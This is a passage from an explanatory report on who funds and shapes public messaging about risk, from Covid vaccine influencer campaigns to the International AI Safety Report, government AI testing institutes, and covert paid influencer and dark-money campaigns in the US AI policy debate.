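| Breza and colleagues | Whether people's area received the videos | Travel and infections | The speakers' expertise, the message or both |
| Alsan and Eichmeyer | Who spoke and what they said | Demand for vaccination | Similarity to the viewer outweighing expertise |
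| Larsen and colleagues | Whether the county received Trump's video | Vaccinations | Surprise, loyalty, a reminder or chance |
| Bartoš and colleagues | Whether people learned how many doctors trusted the vaccines | Vaccinations | A corrected belief about doctors |

### Governments that paid influencers

While researchers were running these trials, governments were hiring online personalities. In August 2020 the British government confirmed that it had paid influencers to promote NHS Test and Trace, the service that tested people for Covid-19 and traced their contacts. The BBC's *Love Island stars and influencers paid to promote Test and Trace* describes posts by former contestants on a television dating show, one of whom told her 1.5 million followers that her test had been free and quick. The service was then reaching about 75% of close contacts in England, below its 80% target.

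The influencers marked the posts as advertisements, but the government did not say at first what it had paid. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, obtained the figure through a freedom of information request. *The government spent £63,000 on influencer marketing for Test and Trace* (2021) reports that the money went to 42 influencers, an average of £1,500 each. Full Fact could find posts from only 11 of them, with about 82,000 likes and comments in total. The government claimed that its influencers had reached more than 7 million people, but neither that figure nor the number of likes and comments shows how many people took a test.

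Colorado paid influencers up to $1,000 each to promote vaccination, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *White House Taps Influencers to Promote COVID-19 Vaccinations*. Their posts carried the label "paid partnership with Colorado Dept of Public Health and Environment", which names the agency, as GAO requires of federal bodies. *To fight vaccine lies, authorities recruit an influencer army* quotes a department official who defended the payments as fair, saying governments too often expect people from diverse communities to do such work for free.

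The White House also recruited more than 50 influencers, many of whom worked unpaid. Good Morning America quotes the reporter Taylor Lorenz, who thought the influencers believed in the cause but were still "getting a lot from the deal". An interview with Anthony Fauci, the president's chief medical adviser, brought status and much attention online. As with the Pentagon's retired officers, a payment label would not reveal this kind of reward.

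### What reviewers criticised in "We Can Do This"

The main US campaign began under Trump and continued under Biden. GAO's *COVID-19 Information on HHS's Public Education Campaign* (2022) describes how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hired two consulting firms in September 2020. One of them, Atlas Research, won a contract of nearly $15 million to make announcements in which entertainers talked to health officials. It compiled a list of more than 250 celebrities, with notes on their political affiliations or statements, any arrests and the groups they would reach best. The firm said it had chosen participants for their audiences, not their politics.

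But a presidential election was two months away, and the campaign's early goals included "defeating despair and inspiring hope". Members of Congress questioned its timing and intent. HHS reviewed the work and cancelled the contract in November. By then Atlas had spent about $2.5 million, but none of its announcements had aired. Officials objected that the project relied entirely on entertainers and did not use traditional, evidence-based communication.

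The other firm, Fors Marsh Group, created "We Can Do This". About 70 federal officials reviewed its material, including scripts and talking points. By November 2021 it had spent almost $295 million, most of it on media work that included interviews with officials and "trusted messengers". GAO did not assess whether the campaign worked. The Washington Examiner's *HHS spent $911 million on COVID-19 propaganda, House report finds* puts the total cost by June 2023 at $911 million.

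Democrats in Congress criticised how the campaign began. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis accused the Trump administration of diverting public health money to put "overtly pro-Trump slogans" into vaccine announcements. House Republicans published a report in October 2024. In their press release, reprinted in *(READ) GOP questions Biden's $900M Covid PR campaign* (2024), they claimed that the campaign exaggerated the vaccines' benefits, contradicted the Food and Drug Administration and reduced trust in health institutions.

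Each party was attacking the other's administration, so neither is an impartial judge. But the Republican complaint raises a real problem for outside messengers. A doctor who repeats an official claim that turns out to be too strong may lose patients' trust, even if the doctor disclosed the payment and believed the claim.

### Why AI risk is a harder subject

A vaccine campaign asks people to do one thing, get vaccinated, and clinical trials have already tested whether that helps them. Researchers could therefore count an extra vaccination as a success even if the person got it because a singer recommended it, since they had the same protection as someone who had read the trials. A campaign about AI risk, by contrast, might ask people to support a law or to take a danger more seriously. Even if it reached many people, it would have misled them if it made them much more worried than the evidence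 justified.

The choice of expert also matters more for AI. Most doctors trusted the vaccines, so a government would probably have received much the same advice whichever doctor it hired. AI experts disagree about how large the risks are, so an official who picks a speaker is to some extent picking an estimate. A government could instead adapt the Czech approach and publish the whole range of expert opinion. That would correct people who wrongly believed experts agreed that the risks were large, or agreed that they were small, but it would not give them a simple recommendation.

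Lay speakers would also have less to offer on AI risk than on vaccination. A neighbour can truthfully say that she was vaccinated and recovered from a sore arm in two days, but she has no comparable experience from which to judge whether a future AI system will be dangerous.

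## Government-backed expert reports and institutes on AI risk

A government can pay many experts to set out what they know about AI and where they disagree, instead of hiring one to speak about it. Britain has done roughly this with the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews research on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to manage the risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Their chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field.

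### Who had the last word

The countries at the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for the report. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to produce it. According to the UK government (2025), a secretariat in Britain's AI Safety Institute supported him, and Britain agreed to keep providing one until the participating countries found a long-term home for the report.

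Britain also paid for much of the work through Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio lists among his affiliations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025) records a directly awarded £720,000 contract for Mila to deliver the 2026 edition. The department had explained in an earlier notice that it needed an outside body to recruit, employ and pay the contributors. Find a Tender, a government procurement site, lists a previous £200,000 contract, also awarded to Mila without competition, on the grounds that nobody else could do the work. Translating the 2026 edition cost another £62,820, according to Contracts Finder (2025).

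The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, which gave the chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Each participating government could nominate one member of an advisory panel, which met at least twice and commented on drafts. A member who still disagreed with the near-final text could have the disagreement noted in a footnote or appendix, but could not block publication. Governments have much more power over the UN's climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line.

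Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for the second edition, in which the panel "provided technical feedback only" and the writing team had full discretion over the content.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Commissioning the report and choosing its chair | The British government |
| Paying the contributors | The British government, through Mila |
| Choosing the writers | The chair, with advice from the secretariat |
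| Commenting on drafts | Governments' nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups |
| Settling the wording | The chair |

This funding is at arm's length and fairly well disclosed. The report's opening pages name the secretariat's staff and state that the Crown owns the copyright, and a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report mentions that Britain commissioned the work. A reader would have to look through procurement notices to learn how much it cost.

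Some influence could still pass through the secretariat, where nine of the fourteen named staff come from the British institute and the other five from Mila. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advised the chair on whom to recruit, coordinated the edits that followed the panel's comments and suggested how to make the text suit policymakers. Done well, this work would improve the report, but outsiders cannot easily tell which sentences it changed.

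Britain's most important decision was probably its choice of chair. Bengio has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed such fears. A sceptical reader may therefore wonder whether Britain picked the expert who was likely to sound the alarm. The list of contributors partly answers this concern, since it includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The report also makes no policy recommendations, and it treats a slowdown in AI progress before 2030 as plausible, along with steady or much faster progress. Bengio can still influence which evidence to emphasise, but he would find it hard to present his own view as everyone's.

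AI companies had a smaller role. Eighteen firms reviewed a draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no writer or senior adviser listed any of those five as an affiliation. As reviewers, the companies could correct errors that others would miss, but they could also press for gentler wording about their own products. The published list of reviewers does not show what changes any of them requested.

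For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks that emerge in the most capable systems. They say they consulted widely beforehand and wanted to complement a new UN scientific panel on AI. Still, Britain had narrowed its own institute's work in much the same direction a year earlier. The chair may simply have agreed with his funder about what mattered most. Either way, a government that uses the report to decide which AI harms to worry about will find much less about the omitted ones.

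### What it means for a government to back the report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations that nominated a panel member, including China, India, France and Saudi Arabia, along with the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Nomination is a weaker form of support than it sounds, because the report does not necessarily represent the views of those governments, or even of everyone who worked on it, and a country could nominate someone and then ignore the findings.

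The UK government also expects the panel's nominees to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to *International AI Safety Report*, its notice listing the panel's members. Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Brazil nominated a university professor, so Canadians might hear the findings from an official and Brazilians from an academic.

The United States was not on the list in 2026, although the 2025 edition had named its Department of Commerce. Bengio said that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. Their reasons are unclear, since the US was also leaving other international agreements at the time, but the administration disliked the subject. According to SpaceDaily, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, argued that same month that focusing policy on "safety and speculative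 risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries.

Individual governments had no veto, so the United States could not demand changes in return for its support and could only withhold its name. Bengio and his writers kept control of the text, but the report lost some of its value as a sign of international agreement because the country with most of the leading AI companies did not back it.

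The report's funding is less secure than its editorial independence. The £720,000 contract was due to end in March 2026, and each new edition needs a sponsor. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* describes how Britain's new government disbanded the department that had paid for the report. One member of the House of Lords warned that the department's replacement would take a year to get going. If ministers lost interest, they could let the report lapse without asking Bengio to change its content.

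The UN panel would then be an alternative source of advice. According to Brookings, it has 40 members from all five UN regions and has already presented its first annual report. Its members and sponsor are different, but Bengio is one of its two chairs, so agreement between the two reports would not amount to two fully independent opinions.

### Testing institutes with new names

Britain and the United States also run institutes that test AI models. Their staff can learn things that no literature review contains, but unlike Bengio's writers, they work for the government.

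Both institutes changed direction in 2025. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department wanted it to arrange voluntary testing with American companies, assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and resist foreign rules that the department considered burdensome.

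The international network to which both countries belong has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a narrower job, since an institute can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack without saying how worried people should be. This narrower focus may help the network reach people who see AI safety as a political cause, but it leaves ministers, companies or journalists to explain what the measurements mean.

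The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members want evaluators to state their aims before testing, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, describe the uncertainties and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The members have not agreed on what evaluators should withhold. A full description of a test might help someone reproduce the dangerous ability it measured. The institutes also depend on companies for access to many unreleased models, and those companies may want some results kept private.

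These are professional norms, and they would not stop a minister from delaying an awkward finding or announcing it in misleading terms. A firewall in broadcasting law is at least meant to prevent that kind of interference.

The American centre's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, illustrates the problem. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than several American ones, and much more likely to carry out malicious requests. It also counted how often the Chinese models repeated inaccurate claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI.

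Other researchers could check much of this work because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. Someone in Paris or Beijing could run similar tests and show any mistakes the centre had made. Lupia calls this possibility verification, and it gives a listener some reason to believe the measurements even if she distrusts the US government.

The choice of what to measure was closer to policy. The centre was required to examine adversaries' systems, and its department wanted American companies to win customers abroad. The department seems much more likely to publicise a report that embarrassed DeepSeek than one that showed it ahead. Lutnick's announcement of bad results for a Chinese company is therefore weak evidence about how Chinese and American models compare overall. The individual test results are better evidence, particularly once somebody outside the US government has repeated them.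 A listener in India or Brazil could reasonably accept that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse and still reject Lutnick's advice about whose AI to buy.

### Grants from a government and the companies it tests

The UK AI Security Institute also pays outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute announced the first grantees in February 2026, when new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. The companies that have contributed include Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

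The institute has good reasons to take a company's money for this research. Developers benefit from the work and can afford to fund it, and having several funders makes it harder for any one of them to dictate the results. But the money also gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with a company it may one day need to criticise, even if none of it pays for testing. Industrial selection is another risk, because a company that plans to build a powerful model can use research on how to control it but may have little use for research on whether anyone should build it.

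Individuals, like institutions, can have divided interests. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) spends public money on ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, used to advise the prime minister on AI, and in 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to keep his post at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She asked how ARIA would protect commercially valuable information and whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

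Recusal means that Clifford would take no part in decisions that affected Anthropic. This works for a single grant application but is less help when a body sets priorities for a whole field, because almost any decision about AI research could affect a company like Anthropic. Onwurah's letter does not allege that Clifford did anything improper, and his knowledge of the industry was presumably one reason for appointing him. But members of the public who hear an ARIA-funded scientist speak about AI risk are unlikely to know about his other job.

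These contracts and grants paid for writers, translators and researchers. None paid for a public campaign like the ones governments ran for vaccines. A government somewhere may have paid influencers or charities to warn people about severe AI risk, but none of these contracts and grants is an example of that.

### Whom people trust on AI

A government considering such a campaign would want to know whom its audience trusts. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mainly from Britain and the United States. They found that people generally supported regulating AI but had only low to moderate trust in technology companies to manage it well, and often did not greatly trust governments either. They warn that the answers depend heavily on how pollsters word the questions, and that few good surveys have repeated the same questions over time.

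*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). 42% of respondents thought AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind when they develop models, 33% thought they do, and about a quarter took neither side. Seismic wants people to demand more regulation, so it had some interest in finding distrust, although the result is similar to what Dreksler and colleagues describe.

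Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that the people most inclined to believe official warnings about AI may already want the government to act, and that those who most need persuading may prefer to listen to the companies.

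None of these questions measures whose *warnings* people would believe. Someone who doubts that a company will build AI safely might still believe its chief engineer's warning that a model is dangerous, and someone who trusts a health ministry might not expect its officials to understand AI. A pollster would need to ask separately about a testing institute's expertise and its motives to learn whether people would believe its warnings, though most people have probably never heard of the institute.

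### Which risk people want to hear about

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six subjects: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (AI that could wipe out humanity). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

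Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Mental health also did badly, mostly because of one message about a chatbot therapist that left someone doubting what was real. Without that message, the subject's average was about zero, which means people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Each subject had only three messages, so one badly worded message can make a whole subject look unpopular.

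The method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them made people more worried or whether anyone later signed a petition. It also doesn't show how the messenger affects the response, because the researchers varied the topic but not the speaker. People might have found the same sentence about extinction more compelling from a Nobel laureate, or less compelling from a ministry.

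A more basic problem is that messages chosen using such results can mislead the public. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, but acknowledge that such a story may lead people to think the danger is more common than it is. That may be acceptable for a campaign group that wants stricter regulation. A government should be more reluctant to accept it, because it owes its citizens an accurate picture of the risks. If ministers were worried mainly about AI-designed weapons but ran a campaign about jobs because it tested better, the public might support the right law and still misunderstand why the government wanted it.

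### An evening at Harvard

Another study looked at whether a talk about extinction could change people's minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He summarised his case in about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, before taking questions from the audience. The two men published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

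They asked the audience before and after the event how likely it was that AI would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents chose from seven ranges and were told to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

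Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. Soares may have given the newcomers arguments they had never considered, or the experts may have been better at spotting weaknesses in his arguments. The groups are too small to tell.

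The audience was not a random sample of the public, or even of Harvard, because its members had chosen to spend an evening hearing a warning that everyone will die. Beforehand, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", in a statement that likened it to pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

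The study also had no control group. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to Soares and knew what he hoped to hear, although the survey was anonymous. Others may have left before filling in the second form because he had not convinced them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. They also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares two explanations for the 35 changed answers. It shows only that rises outnumbered falls by far more than chance would produce if both were equally likely, not that AI is dangerous.

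Soares wrote the argument, delivered it and was one of the two people who reported its effect. Researchers could isolate the messenger's effect as Hovland and Weiss did, by attributing the same script to Soares, the AI Security Institute or an AI company.

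## Paid influencers and undisclosed donors in the AI debate

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). These donors funded two rival networks: Leading the Future, which opposes rules that it thinks would hold AI back, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each network includes an organisation that does not have to disclose its donors. The Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, treats the donors to both networks as one industry.

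### How a donor stays anonymous

A *super PAC* is a political committee that can take unlimited donations from people, companies and unions, and spend them on elections as long as it acts independently of the candidates. It has to name its donors, but a *501(c)(4)*, a "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, does not. Americans use the term "dark money" for what happens when a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC: the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the public never learns who gave to the nonprofit.

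*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced both networks through filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign finance.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($125 million) | Anthropic ($40 million) |
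| Super PAC for Democratic voters | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republican voters | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it discloses its donors, and it funds Build American AI. In the other network, money flows in the opposite direction, from the nonprofit Public First Action to the super PACs.

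### A script to read while cooking

Build American AI speaks to the public about AI itself. In spring 2026, WIRED reported that the group had paid for a campaign by lifestyle influencers. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, and IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describe two phases. In the first, influencers praised American innovation in posts about family routines or getting more done at work. A 1 April post by one of them, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, carried an advertising label but did not name the advertiser.

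The second phase was about China. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented Chinese progress in AI as a threat. In one suggested text, the speaker has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States, worries that China could get their children's data and take American jobs, and ends by siding with Team USA. According to IBTimes UK, the agencies encouraged influencers to make such points while cooking or looking after children. Some refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to turn their videos into political messages.

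WIRED learned this from an employee of one agency, SM4, and from several influencers who had received offers. They are good sources on the price and the script, but they could not know how many other people had accepted. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, pointed out that the agencies had sought "left-of-center" influencers with followers interested in family and lifestyle. However, a Republican operative answered WIRED's questions about the campaign.

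OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to either Leading the Future or Build American AI and had not funded or otherwise supported them. Palantir, a data-analysis company, also denied funding them. The Tech Oversight Project nevertheless called the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded", which blurs the difference between companies and the people who run them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* explains that the Brockmans give in a "personal capacity" and that a co-founder of Palantir gave to super PACs affiliated with Leading the Future. Perplexity, an AI search company, is not allowed to spend on elections because it is a government contractor, but a technically separate entity called Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000.

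OpenAI's denial may therefore be accurate, but viewers can learn little from it about the motive for the videos. Brockman runs the company with its chief executive, so regulation that hurt OpenAI would presumably hurt him too, whichever account the money came from.

Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link the same network to accounts whose owners pretended to be someone else. An account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers in Nevada. It posted ordinary jokes until October, when Build American AI began to campaign publicly. Then it started posting about AI and quarrelling with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-proclaimed sceptic who had begun posting about AI on the same day. The dates alone do not prove that one organisation ran both accounts, but if one did, it was staging both sides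 of an argument and making its opponents look foolish.

### A dozen posts and a shared typo

In January 2026 about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act within 27 hours of each other. The bill would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to American adversaries. The first posts appeared the day after President Trump formally approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip.

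Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compares the wording. (Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies.) Seven of the accounts warned that the bill would "strip" Trump of power, and three named Hakeem Jeffries as a Democrat who might gain a veto. Two typed "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, an error more likely to come from pasting the same text than from chance. Several writers blamed the Democrats for the bill, although its sponsor and all its co-sponsors were Republicans.

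Some of these influencers had apparently worked on earlier campaigns for Influenceable, a company that pays conservatives to post. But Model Republic acknowledges that these posts may have been unpaid, since like-minded people also share talking points without being paid. Laura Loomer, who wrote one of the posts, has strongly denied taking money for her posts. The shared wording is only weak evidence of payment, though it is good evidence that the posts had a common source.

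The common source matters to a reader even if nobody was paid. Suppose commentators are 1.5 times as likely to attack a bill if it is bad as if it is good (an invented figure). If twelve of them had judged the bill independently, their attacks would multiply the odds that it was bad by about 130, and a reader who began undecided should end up 99% sure that it was. If all twelve copied one document, only its author had made a judgment, and the same reader should be only about 60% sure. If that author was working for someone who wanted the bill defeated regardless of its merits, the posts are hardly evidence that it is bad.

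### Following the links

By November the Midas Project had found a way to detect paid posts without relying on their wording. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably earned money for more than a year by promoting articles about AI, most of which were favourable to the industry. Most of their promotional posts did not mention a sponsor.

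Dowdell started from the links in the posts. Each click went through an intermediary address, mycreator.studio, which recorded the influencer and the campaign before redirecting the reader to the article. He connected this address to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, in two ways. Links that WIRED had traced to Urban Legend in an earlier investigation passed through the same address. Many of the links also led to web addresses with a tag that gave "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor, and every address that listed a source included Urban Legend.

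Evidence that Urban Legend paid influencers comes from an archived copy of its software, which contained terms under which they "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations that the company could trace to them. An influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to become a paid influencer, with a referral link to Urban Legend.

This evidence is much stronger than a shared typo, but the conclusion is still an inference. The archived terms date from December 2023, so the company may have changed them. They also base the fee on what readers do, so an influencer whose followers ignored a link might have earned nothing from it. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports that after the Midas Project contacted Urban Legend, the influencers' new links went through a different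 address. Cybernews thinks the company was trying to hide its involvement. Whatever the reason, the timing supports the claim that Urban Legend controlled the links.

Dowdell could not identify the client in most cases. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) with links to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. According to TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, the investigators found no conclusive evidence that Nvidia was involved, though it stood to gain from the exports. Urban Legend declined to comment to the Midas Project, and TechRadar says Nvidia, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action did not respond.

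The content suggests that more than one client paid for it. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and a common theme was that OpenAI and Anthropic were too "woke". A group that gets much of its money from OpenAI's president would be unlikely to pay for that message. Three of the articles even urged caution about AI. Urban Legend seems to sell its influencers' attention to whoever wants it, including clients who disagree with each other.

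The client behind an influencer's post may also have paid for the news article it linked to, in which case readers who clicked through to check a claim found a second advertisement instead of an independent source. Model Republic found that the site Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as sponsored. Another site, Upward News, sells what it calls "native editorial advertisements". It published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to that article within two and a half hours.

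The Midas Project wants stronger AI safety practices, so it hopes to find things like a covert industry campaign. But it has published its data on the links, and anyone who doubts the pattern can check the data.

### Unnamed donors who want more regulation

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its most important AI policy. In April 2026, Transformer pointed out that the group was hiding most of its donors.

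Anthropic, the only donor that Public First Action had publicly named, gave the nonprofit $20 million on condition that none of it would influence federal elections. Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which exist to influence elections. That money must therefore have come from someone else, whom voters could not identify. The nonprofit declined to discuss its donors.

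Anthropic's total has since grown to $40 million, and the filings that Koltai examined show that Public First Action has now sent about $24 million to the three super PACs. If Anthropic's condition covers everything it gave, unnamed donors supplied more than four times as much election money as Transformer could find in April.

The condition also separates Anthropic from the election spending less than it appears to. If Anthropic pays for an organisation's staff, polling and events, other people's donations can go to the super PACs. Some people linked to Anthropic have also given directly to the super PACs, which must by law disclose their donors. They include Jan Leike, who leads the company's alignment research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

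Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs under his own name, told Transformer that hiding some donors "seems pretty standard". That is true of American politics, and some donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as working for an AI company that opposes regulation. Still, Leading the Future has been the more open of the two about its donors, because it names everyone who pays for its election campaigns and conceals only the other donors to Build American AI.

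Supporters of AI safety also recruit online personalities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of AI, has spent $8 million on a campaign for regulation, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026). In one advertisement a mother describes her child's suicide, the kind of story that the Seismic Foundation's researchers had recommended. A public relations company, People First, ran a web page recruiting building workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make videos for a campaign called Protect What's Human.

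Huxiu, a Chinese business site, considers this the same technique that Build American AI used, since each side pays ordinary-looking people to deliver its message. The comparison is partly fair, but a mother describing her own loss knows something her audience does not, whereas an influencer who has just received a page about Chinese data collection has nothing to add to it. The bigger question about the mother's story is how typical it is.

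The most extreme script came from a funder nobody has identified. In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder told her YouTube audience that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to say that AI would soon destroy humanity. As Huxiu recounts it, the firm would not say who was paying, but it had already chosen which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She declined. Her account is the only evidence for this, and a video about refusing such an offer is good for a YouTuber's reputation. Still, it resembles what WIRED heard from influencers approached by the other side of the debate.

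### Where US rules require a label

Influencers usually don't have to disclose that they were paid to recommend a policy. Coffee & Covid's *PAID PER POST* (2026), a partisan blog's summary of a New York Times investigation, explains that the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure rule for paid endorsements covers commercial products but exempts political content. The Federal Election Commission has been asking Congress since 2013 for the power to regulate paid political posts.

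| Who pays, and for what | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| A company, for an influencer's post about its product | The influencer must disclose the payment |
| A company or nonprofit, for an influencer's post about a policy | Usually nothing |
| A super PAC, for an influencer's post about a candidate | The super PAC reports the payment to the FEC, but the post needs no label |
| Anyone, for a television advertisement against a bill | The advertisement must say who paid |
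| A donor, for the work of a 501(c)(4) | The nonprofit need not name the donor |
| A foreign company or government, for a message to Americans | Whoever spreads it must register with the Justice Department |

The row on television comes from Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, which contrasts the television norm with the lack of one on social media. The last row summarises the Foreign Agents Registration Act, as described in Straight Arrow's *Comedian’s alleged 'fishy' $25k job offer illuminates sponsored information industry*. If a Chinese chip maker hired an American influencer to oppose export controls, the influencer would have to register, but an American chip maker could buy the same post without anyone telling the audience.

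Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI hires influencers to promote its product, which falls under the first row. Build American AI falls under the second when it hires them to promote American AI in general. Viewers might see little difference between the two kinds of video. The ban on covert propaganda that GAO enforces does not cover them either, since it applies only to federal agencies.

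Some states require more disclosure than federal law does. Texas has required disclosure of paid political posts since 2024, after influencers defended the state's attorney general during his impeachment in what looked like a campaign by Influenceable. California makes campaigns report payments that pass through subcontractors. Reporters used those records to follow money from the billionaire Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor, through three marketing companies to one influencer. Ordinary federal reports might have shown only the payment to the first company. Build American AI also worked through agencies, so even a rule requiring it to list its payments might have revealed only the names of a few marketing firms.

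The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules that would make it easier to trace such money to its source. A public record of the payment would help journalists months later, but viewers need a label on the post itself, before the video influences them.

### What a label costs the speaker

Marketing agencies seem to think that paid partnership labels reduce the value of a post. In June 2026 one agency offered Kendall Boyle, a TikTok user in Michigan with about 21,000 followers, money for videos about the cost of living. Coffee & Covid quotes the agency's assurance that "the paid partnership label will not be included in any posts". Boyle refused. Campaign-finance experts quoted by the Israeli newspaper Globes similarly believe that people have learned to resist obvious advertising but still absorb what sounds like a sincere personal opinion.

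The Indonesian vaccination experiment, in which naming a source cut retweets, gives this some support. If the effect of a distrusted name fades within weeks, as it did for Hovland and Weiss's readers, a label may protect people best against appeals for immediate action, such as calling a member of Congress before a vote. It would protect them less against a year of posts that slowly make one side's view of AI feel normal.

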